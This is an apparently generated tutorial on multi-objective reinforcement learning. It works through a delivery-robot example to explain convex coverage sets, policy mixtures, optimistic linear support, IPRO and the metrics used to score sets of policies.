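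When an exact set is too large, an approximate one may be enough. For long-run average rewards, *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) shows how to approximate a Pareto curve to within a chosen error ε. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε, but exponential in the number of objectives. *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (2026) proves that smaller approximations exist when the attainable values form a convex set, but the proof does not by itself give a fast way to find them.

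For the robot, keeping only A and C would cost at most one point of utility, and that only at equal weights.

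## When a convex coverage set is enough

The set {A, B, C} is enough for operators whose utility is a weighted sum, but many people have other preferences. Roijers and colleagues return to their mining company, which can now dig at a site with only one mineral, a site with only the other, or a site with some of both but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it keeps two groups of customers satisfied, even if no prices would make it the most profitable. The delivery robot's operators might judge a policy by the objective on which it scores lower, which gives the utility min(performance, safety).

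In Roijers and colleagues' taxonomy, whether such users need more than a CCS depends on whether the utility is linear and whether policies may randomise. The table shows which set is enough when the exact utility is unknown before training. It applies when more of any objective is never worse and users care about expected values, not the outcome of each run.

| | Policies may randomise | Policies must be deterministic |
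|---|---|---|
| Utility is a weighted sum | CCS | CCS |
| Any increasing utility | CCS and mixtures of its policies | Pareto coverage set, including policies with memory |

Only one of the four cases requires a Pareto coverage set. Roijers and colleagues call this surprising because most of the field treats the Pareto front as the solution. They knew of no earlier work that had stated this result explicitly. If the operators know their utility in advance, a single policy is enough in every case, although it may be hard to find.

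### Mixing neighbouring policies

The top row follows from the earlier result that neither randomness nor memory can raise the best weighted sum. The case that allows any increasing utility and random choices needs a separate argument.

The value vector of a mixture is the weighted average of its members' value vectors. Mixing A and B equally gives (3, 7), which dominates D, and mixing B and C equally gives (6, 4), which dominates E. Operators who accept mixtures therefore need neither D nor E.

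The same holds in general. For any policy, some mixture of CCS policies is at least as good on every objective:

1. Take a policy with value vector v, and suppose that no mixture of CCS policies is at least as good as v on every objective.
2. Consider all points that some mixture equals or exceeds on every objective. They form a convex region, because averaging two mixtures gives another mixture. The region extends without limit towards lower values, and v lies outside it.
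3. A straight line (or a plane, with three objectives) separates v from the region. Its equation is w·x = constant, and the weights w can't be negative, or the region would cross the line somewhere far down.
4. At these weights, v scores higher than every policy in the CCS. This contradicts the definition of a CCS.

Roijers and colleagues add that one should mix only neighbours, which are policies that tie for best at some weights. A and B are neighbours, and so are B and C, but A and C never tie for best. An equal mix of A and C gives (4, 5), which is worse than B on both objectives.

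With the utility min(performance, safety), B is the best of the six policies. Its performance is 5 and its safety is 6, so it scores 5. If the operators run C with probability q and B otherwise, the expected performance and safety are (5 + 2q, 6 − 4q), which are equal when q = 1/6. This mixture scores 5.33, although any single run still follows either B or C. The operators can find it after training, using only the value vectors of the CCS.

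### Randomness and memory in a one-state problem

A policy can also combine two others by switching between them on a schedule. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, by Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, describes a delivery company with two large clients and a truck that can serve only one at a time. The company doesn't want to neglect either client, so its utility is the smaller of the two clients' totals. A deterministic policy that ignores the past always serves the same client, so its utility is 0.

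Roijers and colleagues adapt an example with the same structure from White's 1982 paper. It has one state and three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). For the truck, these actions could be deliveries to a northern client, deliveries to a southern client, and a split load that wastes time on the road. With a discount factor of 0.9, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Value vector | Smaller total |
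|---|---|---|
| Always north | (30, 0) | 0 |
| Always south | (0, 30) | 0 |
| Always split | (10, 10) | 10 |
| Alternate, starting north | (15.8, 14.2) | 14.2 |
| Toss a coin once, then always north or always south | (15, 15) | 15 |

Among the three policies that always take the same action, none dominates another. But alternating dominates always splitting when the discount factor γ is high enough. Alternating earns 3 on the northern objective at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, for a total of 3/(1 − γ²). Its southern total is 3γ/(1 − γ²), because those rewards come one step later. Always splitting earns 1/(1 − γ) on each. Multiplying everything by 1 − γ² leaves two comparisons:

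- north: 3 against 1 + γ, which alternating always wins
- south: 3γ against 1 + γ, which alternating wins when γ > 0.5

The threshold of 0.5 applies only to this schedule. With γ = 0.4, a policy that goes north once and south from then on has value (3, 2), while always splitting has value of about (1.67, 1.67).

At every discount factor, the mixture dominates the policy of always splitting, since it earns an average of 1.5 per step on each objective. A deterministic schedule could do just as well here when γ is at least 0.5. With γ = 0.9, for example, every number from 0 to 10 is the sum of some selection from 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, so the truck could choose its northern days to make both totals exactly 15. A deterministic policy with memory can therefore sometimes replace a random one, but its schedule is more complicated than a coin toss.

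The CCS in this example contains only two policies, always north and always south, and each gives the company a utility of 0. A CCS can therefore lack a good option for someone who must choose a single member, even though the best mixture can be built from its members.

### Randomising within a run

Unlike a mixture policy, a stochastic stationary policy chooses its action at random each time it visits a state. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the value vectors of all stationary policies, including stochastic ones, form a convex set. So if A and B are available, some stationary policy is worth exactly (3, 7). Lu and colleagues present this result as correcting a long-held belief that these values form an irregular shape, but note that it also follows from older work on constrained problems. The values of deterministic policies can still form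 an irregular shape, as the robot's do.

Choosing A's action half the time in every state would not usually give the midpoint, because the choices affect which states the robot visits. Luo and Pappas (2026) work out where to randomise and how often for problems with long-run average costs, in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. Neighbouring corners of the set of attainable values belong to deterministic policies that differ in one state, much as Li and colleagues found for discounted problems. The agent can reach a point between two such policies by randomising only in that state.

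Suppose policy 1 spends a fraction ν₁ of all time steps in that state, and policy 2 a fraction ν₂. To give policy 1 a share b of the average, the agent should choose its action with probability

p = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂)

With ν₁ = 0.1, ν₂ = 0.3 and b = 1/2, this probability is 1/4. The agent takes ten steps on average to return to the state after policy 1's action, compared with 3⅓ after policy 2's action, so it has to choose policy 1's action less often to spend equal time following each policy.

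Luo and Pappas also prove that any strictly increasing utility that has an optimal policy has one that combines at most K deterministic policies, where K is the number of objectives. They apply their results to a sensor that sends estimates over an unreliable link and must balance accuracy against the number of transmissions. Every corner policy is a threshold rule that transmits once a set time has passed since the last successful update, so the whole front can be found by comparing neighbouring thresholds, without solving any MDP. When they added a nonlinear penalty for frequent transmission, the best policy lay between two corners. Their proofs require a finite model in which every stationary policy settles into a single recurring group of states.

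Finding such policies is harder for a learning algorithm that receives only weighted rewards. At a weight of 1/3 on performance, A, B and all their mixtures tie, so training could return any of them. No other weights make (3, 7) optimal.

Lu and colleagues solve this by adding the same bonus to every objective's reward. The bonus is a constant α times the entropy of the policy's choice, which is 0 when the policy is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose the robot makes a single choice between A and B, picking A with probability p. At a weight of w on performance, it now maximises

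p(8 − 7w) + (1 − p)(6 − w) + αH(p)

where H(p) is the entropy, measured with natural logarithms. The best probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2 − 6w)/α))

With α = 0.2, the robot chooses A 73% of the time at w = 0.30, 50% at w = 1/3 and 38% at w = 0.35. The switch from A to B is now gradual instead of sudden, and a weight of 1/3 gives exactly (3, 7). Lu and colleagues prove more generally that, with the bonus, each choice of positive weights has one best value vector, which changes continuously with the weights.

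The disadvantage is that the agent no longer maximises only what the operators care about. If F were a third option, the robot would sometimes choose it too, very rarely at α = 0.2 but more often with a larger bonus. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, larger bonuses made training faster and more stable, but final performance fell at α = 0.8.

On four simulated robots, their algorithm, CAPQL, achieved higher average weighted returns than versions of two earlier methods. The test weights were all fairly close to equal, and weighted returns measure linear utility, so the experiments don't show whether an operator could obtain a specific compromise such as (3, 7). Deschamps and colleagues describe CAPQL's policies as not stochastic, which is hard to reconcile with its bonus for randomness.

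### Training directly for a known utility

Operators who know their nonlinear utility can train one policy for it instead of computing a coverage set. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) studies this approach for concave utilities, under which each extra unit of an objective is worth no more than the one before. Such utilities can express a preference for fairness between objectives.

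Policy-gradient methods improve a policy in small steps, and each step depends on how much a small increase in each objective's return would raise the utility. This slope depends on the policy's true expected returns, which the algorithm must estimate from runs. Suppose the utility is the logarithm of a return whose true expected value is 2, so the slope is 1/2. If the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 3, it is right on average, but the estimated slope is 1 or 1/3, which averages 2/3. The algorithm would therefore, on average, overestimate the benefit of improving this objective.

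Larger batches of runs reduce the bias but require more samples. According to Ganesh and Aggarwal, earlier policy-gradient methods needed a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴ to come within ε of the best utility, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a tenfold gain in accuracy would take about 10,000 times as many samples. Their method mostly uses small batches and occasionally adds a correction from a large one, scaled up to compensate for its rarity. It needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², or 100 times as many for the same gain. For smoother utilities, such as the logarithm when returns stay safely above 0, most of the bias cancels and a standard method achieves the same rate.

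Neither result covers min(performance, safety), because that function's slope changes abruptly where the two objectives are equal, which is also where the robot's best mixture lies.

### When policies must be deterministic

Random choices are sometimes unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues give the example of clinical treatment, where choosing a patient's care at random may be inappropriate. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2024), in *Divide and Conquer*, add that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, interpretability or accountability.

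D and E then matter. If the operators' utility is min(3 × performance, safety), D scores 6.5, B scores 6, and no other policy scores above 5. An equal mixture of A and B would score 7, but the operators can't use it. If their utility is min(performance, 2 × safety), E scores highest, with 6, followed by B with 5 and C with 4. Keeping only the CCS would therefore lower the operators' best score by half a point in the first case and one point in the second. The loss can be much larger. In the truck example, a company restricted to policies that always take the same action would get 10 from splitting loads and 0 from either policy in the CCS.

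Roijers and colleagues describe two ways to avoid computing the whole front. One is to allow a slack ε, so that the set can omit a policy if another policy in the set is at most ε worse on every objective. With a slack of 1, {A, B, C} is enough for the robot even without mixtures, because B is half a point below D on safety and one point below E on performance.

The other is to assume fairness between objectives, meaning that when the sum is the same, a smaller difference between two objectives is always better. For the robot, this would leave only B. For instance, A is worth (1, 8), which is worse than the more even (5, 4) with the same sum, and B dominates (5, 4). But this is a strong assumption, and it makes little sense for performance and safety when their units are arbitrary.

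#### Learning sets of value vectors

Unlike a weighted sum, the Tchebycheff function can make any Pareto-optimal policy the best one, including D. But its utility is not additive over time, so Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to find the optimum.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) presents Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated value vectors for each state and action, since several continuations may be worth having. Ordinary Q-learning keeps only one number, an estimate of the return that follows. Pareto Q-learning stores the average immediate reward separately from the set of future vectors and adds them when it needs the total, so it can update the sets and follow a learned policy consistently.

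In the truck example, the company can work out a plan from a value vector. Suppose it chooses (15.8, 14.2) with a discount factor of 0.9. Going north earns (3, 0), which leaves (12.8, 14.2) to collect. Dividing by 0.9 gives the value needed from the next step on, about (14.2, 15.8). This is the same target with the clients swapped, so the truck goes south next and continues to alternate.

Van Moffaert and Nowé claim that the algorithm can learn the entire Pareto front of deterministic policies with memory, whatever its shape and even when transitions are random, if it tries every action in every state often enough. Röpke and colleagues, however, write that successful methods for this problem had been limited to deterministic environments, and that they knew of none that produced the front in general. Mifrani also found that, when transitions are random, White's equations can combine plans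 that a policy without memory cannot follow. The algorithm's sets can also become very large, because the number of deterministic policies with memory grows exponentially with the length of the task.

#### Searching with constrained problems

Röpke and colleagues' method, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), learns one policy at a time. It uses a solver that is given a minimum value for each objective and searches for a Pareto-optimal policy that exceeds all of these minimums.

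1. Find the best policy for each objective separately, and use the highest and lowest values to draw a box around the front.
2. Pick a corner of the unexplored region and give its values to the solver as minimums.
3. If the solver finds a policy, discard the points that this policy dominates, and also those better than it on every objective, since no policy can reach them.
4. If the solver finds nothing, discard every point that exceeds all the minimums.
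5. Repeat until every remaining point is within a chosen tolerance of a policy already found.

For the robot, the first step finds A and C, and the box runs from (1, 2) to (7, 8). The solver could return B when asked for more than 1 on performance and more than 2 on safety. That leaves two regions, between A and B and between B and C. Any Pareto-optimal policy still missing must be within 2 points of A, B or C on both objectives, so operators with a tolerance of 2 could stop here. If they continue, a query for more than 1 on performance and more than 6 on safety finds D, and a query for more than 5 on performance and more than 2 on safety finds E. Four more queries find nothing, which proves that the front is complete.

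Röpke and colleagues prove that this error bound never increases and that IPRO reaches any positive tolerance after finitely many queries. If kⱼ is the range of objective j divided by the tolerance, rounded up, the number of queries is at most

k₁k₂…kₘ − (k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1)…(kₘ − 1)

With a range of 6 on both objectives and a tolerance of 0.5, each k is 12 and the limit is 144 − 121 = 23 queries. With six objectives of the same range, the limit is about 1.2 million. These are worst cases, but each query requires solving a constrained problem, which may involve training a policy.

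In experiments, IPRO matched or outperformed methods that make stronger assumptions about the front or the environment. Its proofs assume a solver that is always correct, but a neural network can fail to find a policy that exists. IPRO would then discard a region that still contains part of the front. If a later result contradicts an earlier one, IPRO goes back and replays the search, but it cannot detect an error that no later result contradicts.

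## How linear support finds the set

Fixing the weights turns an MOMDP into an ordinary MDP, and a standard algorithm (here called the solver) can then find a best policy for those weights without listing all the others. To build a CCS, we only have to choose which weights to give the solver, but there are infinitely many, and each call can take a lot of computation.

### Grids of weights

The simplest method is to try evenly spaced weights. With performance weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the delivery robot's solver returns A four times, B three times and C four times. Eight of the eleven calls repeat a policy already found.

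A grid can also miss policies. Suppose the robot had a seventh policy, G, with a performance of 3 and a safety of 7.1. G is the best policy only for performance weights between about 0.310 and 0.355, so the solver would never return it on this grid. The loss in utility would be small, at most 0.07. But operators comparing the finished policies would see performance jump from 1 to 5 and wouldn't know that G was an option.

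Finer grids miss less, but the number of points grows quickly as objectives are added. With steps of 0.1, a grid has 11 points for two objectives, 66 for three and 3,003 for six. With steps of 0.01, six objectives need about 97 million points. If some weights are more likely than others, the search can concentrate on those. *Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning Under Uncertainty* (Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues, 2014) proposes a method that samples weights according to a prior over users' preferences.

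A grid shows where policies could be missing. If the solver returns A at both 0.1 and 0.2, A is also best everywhere in between. Each policy's score is a straight line over the weights, so a policy that beat A between the two points would also beat it at one of them. The grid can miss a policy only between neighboring points where the solver returns different policies. On the robot's grid, these are the intervals from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.7. A finer grid makes such intervals narrower, but it cannot rule out a missing policy unless a grid point falls exactly on the corner weight, where the best known policy changes. Linear support calculates the corner weights and tests them.

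### Why testing the corners is enough

The method comes from research on POMDPs, where beliefs play the role of weights. Cheng's 1988 thesis, *Algorithms for partially observable Markov decision processes*, introduced a linear support algorithm that improves an approximate upper surface until it is exact. According to the tutorial *POMDPs for Dummies*, the algorithm picks a point, finds the best vector there, and checks whether that vector's region is correct at all of its corners.

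Let S be the set of policies found so far. At weights w, a missing policy with value vector u improves on S by

w·u − (the highest w·v of any v in S)

Cheng's theorem says that the largest improvement that any missing policy offers, at any weights, occurs at a corner weight of S. The extremes, where one objective has all the weight, count as corner weights. For two objectives, the proof takes three steps:

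1. Take any missing policy. Between two neighbouring corner weights, the same policy in S is best throughout, so the improvement is the difference between two straight lines. This difference is also a straight line.
2. A straight line over an interval is highest at one of the ends, and both ends are corner weights.
3. This holds for every interval and every missing policy, so it also holds for the largest improvement overall.

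With three objectives, the intervals become convex polygons and the lines become planes. A plane over a convex polygon is highest at one of its corners, so the argument still works.

For example, suppose S contains only A and C. B's improvement is −2 when all the weight is on either safety or performance, and it reaches its maximum of 1 at 0.5, the corner weight where A and C tie. The theorem also explains why D and F came closest to the upper surface at 1/3 and E at 2/3 in the earlier table of smallest gaps, since both weights are corners.

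If no policy improves on S at any corner weight, then no policy improves on it at any other weight, and S is a CCS. A finite number of tests is therefore enough to prove that S is complete. In *Accelerated Vector Pruning for Optimal POMDP Solvers*, Walraven and Spaan use the same geometry to test whether a vector is worth keeping. They prove that each corner of the linear program for this test corresponds to a corner of the upper surface.

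### Optimistic linear support

Cheng's algorithm assumes that testing a corner takes little computation. In an MOMDP, each test means solving an entire MDP, so the order of the tests matters, especially if time may run out. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2014), in *Linear Support for Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs*, therefore introduced optimistic linear support (OLS), which tests one corner at a time, starting with the one where the possible gain is largest. They also note that the method suits multi-objective problems better than POMDPs because its running time is exponential in the number of POMDP states, which correspond to objectives, and most multi-objective problems have few objectives.

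OLS keeps the set S, a list of tested weights with the best score at each, and a queue of weights still to test. It works as follows:

1. Put the extreme weights in the queue with infinite priority.
2. Take the weight with the highest priority and call the solver, which returns a best policy for that weight and its value vector u.
3. If S already contains u, record the weight as tested and go back to step 2.
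4. Otherwise, delete from the queue every corner weight at which u scores higher than all of S. These corners are now below the upper surface.
5. Find the new corner weights, where u ties with policies in S and nothing else in S scores higher. Add u to S and record the weight as tested.
6. Calculate an upper limit on the gain at each new corner, and put the corner in the queue if this limit exceeds a chosen tolerance ε.
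7. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty or time runs out.

OLS can carry out step 5 without recalculating the whole surface. With d objectives, it collects the policies that were best at the deleted corners and any edges of the weight region that meet there. For each combination of d − 1 of these policies and edges, it solves a small system of linear equations to find the weights at which they meet u.

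#### Bounding the possible gain

Step 6 needs a limit on how good an undiscovered policy could be at a weight that OLS has not tested yet. OLS gets this limit from the scores at the tested weights. An exact solver has already proved that no policy can score higher at those weights than the best one found there. Any undiscovered value vector v must respect all of these limits, so the highest score it could have at a corner weight w is the solution of a linear program:

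maximise w·v
subject to w′·v ≤ (best score at w′), for every tested weight w′

The possible gain at w is this maximum minus the best score in S. The algorithm is called "optimistic" because it assumes a policy this good might exist.

With two objectives, one can solve the program by drawing a straight line on the plot of policies' lines over the weights. The line joins the best scores at the nearest tested weights on either side of w. Its height at w is the program's maximum, because any policy's line that passed above it there would also exceed the best score at one of those two weights.

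OLS sets priorities by relative gain, which is the possible gain divided by the maximum from the linear program. Relative gains make sense only when scores are positive. If both objectives were costs, entered as negative numbers, every relative gain would be negative, and the algorithm as written would stop after the extremes. Using the absolute gain avoids this problem.

### Five calls for the delivery robot

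With a tolerance of zero, OLS runs as follows on the robot:

| Call | Weight on performance | Best score in S before the call | Highest possible score | Possible gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | unlimited | unlimited | A |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | unlimited | unlimited | C |
| 3 | 1/2 | 4.50 | 7.50 | 3.00 | B |
| 4 | 2/3 | 5.33 | 6.00 | 0.67 | nothing new |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5.67 | 6.33 | 0.67 | nothing new |

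The first call considers only safety, and the second only performance. The first corner is at w = 1/2, where A's score, 8 − 7w, and C's score, 2 + 5w, are both 4.5. The joining line runs from 8 at w = 0 to 7 at w = 1, so its height at the corner is 7.5. A policy worth (7, 8), as good as C on performance and as good as A on safety, would score 7.5 there. The possible gain is therefore 7.5 − 4.5 = 3.

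No such policy exists, but the third call finds B, which scores 5.5. B's line removes the corner at 1/2 and creates new ones where it meets A's line at 1/3 and C's at 2/3. The possible gain is 2/3 at both new corners, but the relative gain is about 0.105 at 1/3 and 0.111 at 2/3, so OLS tests 2/3 first. The solver finds nothing better at either corner. The queue is then empty, which proves that {A, B, C} is a CCS.

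OLS never has to evaluate D, E or F. Roijers and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a problem that has the same three value vectors in its CCS and seven others outside it, which OLS never generates. If the robot also had policy G, the test at 1/3 would find it. OLS would then need to test two new corners, at about 0.310 and 0.355, for a total of seven calls.

### How many calls it takes

Suppose there are two objectives and the smallest CCS has n policies, with n at least 2. Every call has one of two results:

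- **It finds a new policy.** This happens n times.
- **It finds nothing new.** The upper surface is then exact at that corner, so no later policy can remove it, and it is one of the final corners. A surface made of n lines has n − 1 corners, and OLS tests each at most once.

The total is at most n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1 calls, which is five for the robot and seven with policy G.

Ties can change the number of solver calls. Suppose the robot had another policy worth (7, 1). When only performance counts, the solver might return this policy instead of C, since both score 7. OLS would still find C, but only at a later corner, and it would need six calls. The final set would also contain the dominated policy, which is harmless but makes the set larger. Giving safety a very small positive weight would avoid the tie, but OLS could then miss a policy that is best only at even smaller weights.

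With three objectives, according to Roijers and colleagues, each new policy removes one corner and adds three, so there are about twice as many corners as policies. OLS therefore needs about three calls per policy. Their worst-case bound on the number of corners grows with the square of the number of policies for four or five objectives, and with the cube for six or seven.

Later calls can need less computation than the first ones because neighbouring policies are often similar. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015), in *Point-Based Planning for Multi-Objective POMDPs*, reuse policies and values from earlier calls to speed up later ones. In their experiments, reuse made the method faster and improved its approximations.

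### What the result guarantees

With an exact solver and a tolerance of zero, OLS always finishes with an exact CCS. Each policy it adds is best at the weights that produced it, so the policy belongs in the set. OLS stops only when no possible gain remains at any corner, and by Cheng's theorem the set is then complete. It always stops because a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies and therefore finitely many possible corners. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) uses this argument for a related algorithm.

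OLS is also useful if it has to stop early. The largest possible gain left in the queue limits how much the current set can lose at any weights, including untested ones. After two calls, the robot's operators would know that {A, C} is at most 3 points below the best score at every weight, although the true loss is at most 1. After the third call, the limit falls to 2/3, but the set is already complete and the true loss is zero, so the last two calls only confirm that nothing is missing.

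OLS can also stop early, at a chosen tolerance ε. Roijers and colleagues define an ε-CCS as a subset of the CCS whose relative loss is at most ε at every weight, and prove that OLS returns one. In the robot example, OLS with ε = 0.2 would stop after the third call, because both remaining relative gains are below 0.12. Cheng had already called the ability to find an approximate surface the most important feature of linear support.

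These guarantees depend on the solver. If it returns a policy that is slightly worse than the best, the limits in the linear program are too low, and OLS may conclude that a corner is finished when it is not. But if the solver always comes within δ of the best score and OLS tests every remaining corner, no missing policy can gain more than δ at a corner or, by Cheng's theorem, anywhere else. *Variational Multi-Objective Coordination*, by Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues, takes this approach, replacing the exact solver with a faster one whose error has a known bound. Deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate values, offers no such bound, as *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

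### Running times

The most detailed timings come from the 2014 paper that introduced OLS and a longer 2015 article on the same algorithms. Both study coordination graphs, in which a team of agents makes one joint decision. The team's payoff is a sum of local payoffs that each depend on only a few agents. In one benchmark, a company decides every morning which nearby mine to send each village's van to. The objectives are gold and silver, whose prices change.

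Roijers and colleagues used variable elimination as the solver, which removes agents one by one and replaces each with a table of its best responses to its neighbours' actions. They compared OLS with CMOVE, one of their earlier methods, which computes a small CCS each time it removes an agent.

On random graphs with two objectives, exact OLS took on average a sixteenth of CMOVE's time. CMOVE took 74 seconds for 85 agents, while OLS took 71 seconds for 110. Allowing a relative loss of up to 0.1% cut OLS's time for 110 agents to 5.7 seconds, and allowing up to 1% cut it to 1.3 seconds. The time fell because OLS had fewer policies to find, with an average of 44.5 in the exact CCS and 5.5 in the 1% version.

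The mining problems were easier because each village is close to only a few mines. Exact OLS solved problems with 250 agents in 4.2 seconds, 500 in 30 seconds and 1,000 in 218 seconds.

OLS also needs little memory beyond what the solver uses, because it stores only the policies found so far, the tested weights and the queue. With memory artificially limited to one kilobyte, CMOVE could handle 40 agents and OLS could handle 65.

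Adding objectives causes more difficulty than adding agents. The table gives the average number of policies OLS found for random problems with 25 agents.

| Objectives | Exact CCS | At most 1% loss | At most 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 68.8 | 41.0 | 34.8 |
| 4 | 295.1 | 242.6 | 221.7 |

A 10% tolerance removes almost three quarters of the policies with two objectives, but only a quarter with four. With 295 policies, there are 294 corners for two objectives, while the bound for four is roughly 43,000. Exact OLS was faster than CMOVE with two or three objectives. OLS with a 10% tolerance was more than 20 times faster than CMOVE with four objectives, but slower with five.

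Roijers and colleagues describe the running time as doubly exponential in the number of objectives, but their own bound suggests slower growth. If the CCS has about cᵈ policies for d objectives, the number of corners is at most about c to the power d²/2, which grows faster than any exponential but more slowly than a double exponential. Either growth rate makes exact OLS impractical for problems like the humanoid with six objectives, unless the CCS is small.

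The times in seconds are a poor guide to MDPs, because none of these problems involves a sequence of decisions. The number of calls is more useful because it depends only on the shape of the upper surface. For a robot with two objectives and a CCS of 45 policies, linear support would need at most 89 calls, however long each one takes.

### Carrying sets through the Bellman equation

OLS handles the objectives in an outer loop around a single-reward solver. The alternative is to change the solver itself to work with sets of value vectors. In 2008, Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan published the best-known method of this kind for MDPs, convex hull value iteration.

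Ordinary value iteration repeatedly applies the Bellman equation until the value of each state stops changing noticeably. Convex hull value iteration does the same with a set of vectors for each state. To update a state, it takes one vector from the set of each possible next state, averages and discounts them, and adds the immediate reward. Like White's equations, it repeats this for every action and every combination of vectors. It then discards any vector that isn't best for any choice of weights, even if no other vector dominates it.

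Without this last step, the sets would grow very quickly. Suppose an action leads to either of two states, each with a set of three vectors. There are nine combinations, but with two objectives at most five can be uniquely best at some weights. For any weights, the best combination uses the best vector from each set. This pair can change only at a corner of one of the sets, and the two sets have four corners in total, which divide the range of weights into five intervals.

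Another linear program finds the weights at which a vector has its largest lead over the others. If that lead is negative, the vector can be discarded. For D, the largest lead over A, B and C is −0.33, at a weight of 1/3, so D is discarded.

Convex hull value iteration also avoids the mistake Mifrani found in White's equations, because with fixed weights the same continuation is best for every run that reaches a given state.

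Methods that carry sets give a result for every starting state at once, while OLS finds a CCS only for the starting states given to the solver. CMOVE, which works similarly to the set-carrying methods, also handled five objectives better than OLS. But such methods usually require a new algorithm for each kind of problem, and CMOVE returns nothing if it stops early. OLS can use any exact solver, including existing solvers written for a single reward, and it has a usable set after the first few solver calls.

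### The same search in other fields

Operations researchers used a similar search for two objectives before Cheng. In 1979, Y. P. Aneja and K. P. K. Nair published a method for transport problems with two costs. It first finds the best solution for each cost separately. It then takes two neighbouring solutions and solves the problem again at the weights where they tie. If this finds a better solution, the method pairs it with each of the two neighbours and repeats the step for both pairs. If not, there is no better solution to find between them.

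For two of the robot's policies, with (P₁, S₁) the safer and (P₂, S₂) the one with higher performance, the weight on performance at which they tie is

w = (S₁ − S₂) / ((S₁ − S₂) + (P₂ − P₁))

A and C give 6/(6 + 6) = 1/2, A and B give 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3, and B and C give 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3. OLS tests these same corners. For two objectives, it mainly adds an order for the tests and a limit on the remaining error.

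Sometimes people only want to know whether a given target is possible and don't need the entire set. Vojtěch Forejt, Marta Kwiatkowska and David Parker addressed such questions in 2012 for probabilistic model checking, which tests whether a system with random behaviour meets its requirements. Their method also solves a sequence of weighted problems, but it chooses the weights to answer that yes-or-no question.

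Suppose the robot's operators know only A and C and ask whether some policy or mixture can achieve a performance of at least 4 and a safety of at least 6. At equal weights, the target (4, 6) scores 5 while A and C each score 4.5, so no mixture of those two can reach it. Calling the solver at equal weights finds B. Running A a quarter of the time and B the rest gives (4, 6.5), which meets the target. If the target were (6, 6), the same call would rule it out, because (6, 6) scores 6 at equal weights and no policy scores more than 5.5.

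## How a set of policies is scored

We can check the delivery robot's convex coverage set by hand because there are only six policies and we know all their values. Learning algorithms usually return incomplete sets, and two algorithms rarely return the same one. Researchers use summary scores to compare these sets, but different scores can rank them differently.

### Expected utility and maximum utility loss

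If users have weighted-sum utilities, a set can be scored by the utility they would get from it. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, take this approach (MORL is short for multi-objective reinforcement learning). Expected utility averages over a distribution of weights:

EU(S) = E[max of w·v over all v in S]

The expected utility of a set S is the average score the user gets by picking the best policy in S for each choice of weights w. If the weight on performance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this is the average height of the upper surface, which is 6.17 for {A, B, C}. Removing B lowers it by less than 3%, to 6.00.

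How much expected utility falls when a policy is dropped depends on the distribution of users' weights. If all users put a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 on performance, B is the best policy for all of them, and dropping it lowers expected utility from 5.50 to 4.80.

Maximum utility loss looks at the worst-off user instead of the average one:

MUL(S) = max over w of [(best score of any policy at w) − (best score in S at w)]

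By Cheng's theorem, the largest loss always occurs at a corner weight of S. For {A, C}, this loss is 1.0 and occurs at equal weights. The formula requires the best possible scores, which are unknown in most learning problems. A common substitute is the best score that any of the compared algorithms achieved, but the true loss may then be larger than the calculated loss.

### Hypervolume and sparsity

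Hypervolume doesn't use weights at all. It is arguably the most commonly reported measure in the field, according to de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. It measures the region that the policies dominate, down to a reference point r that the researcher chooses:

HV(S; r) = volume of all points x with r ≤ x ≤ v for some v in S

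With two objectives, this volume is an area. Measured from the origin, {A, B, C} covers 1 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 36. Adding D and E raises the area to 38.5, though no user with a linear utility would choose either.

Hypervolume makes more sense for users with minimum requirements. Suppose a user requires a minimum performance and a minimum safety, and every pair of minimums from (0, 0) to (7, 8) is equally likely. The chance that some policy in the set meets both requirements is the hypervolume divided by 56, the area of the box that contains all these pairs. This chance is 64% for {A, B, C} and 69% when D and E are added.

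Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring policies. For each objective, one sorts the values, squares the differences between neighbours and adds them up. The total over all objectives is then divided by the number of policies minus one:

SP(S) = (sum of squared gaps on all objectives) / (|S| − 1)

For {A, B, C}, the gaps are 4 and 2 on performance and 2 and 4 on safety, so the sparsity is (16 + 4 + 4 + 16)/2 = 20. Lower sparsity is meant to be better because it lets users choose more finely, but the pair {C, E} has a sparsity of only 3.25 and gives them almost no choice. Sparsity also depends on the units of each objective.

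| Set | Expected utility (uniform weights) | Maximum utility loss | Hypervolume | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6.17 | 0 | 36.0 | 20.0 |
| A, C | 6.00 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 72.0 |
| A, D, B, E, C | 6.17 | 0 | 38.5 | 5.3 |
| A, D, B, E | 5.98 | 1.0 | 36.5 | 5.9 |

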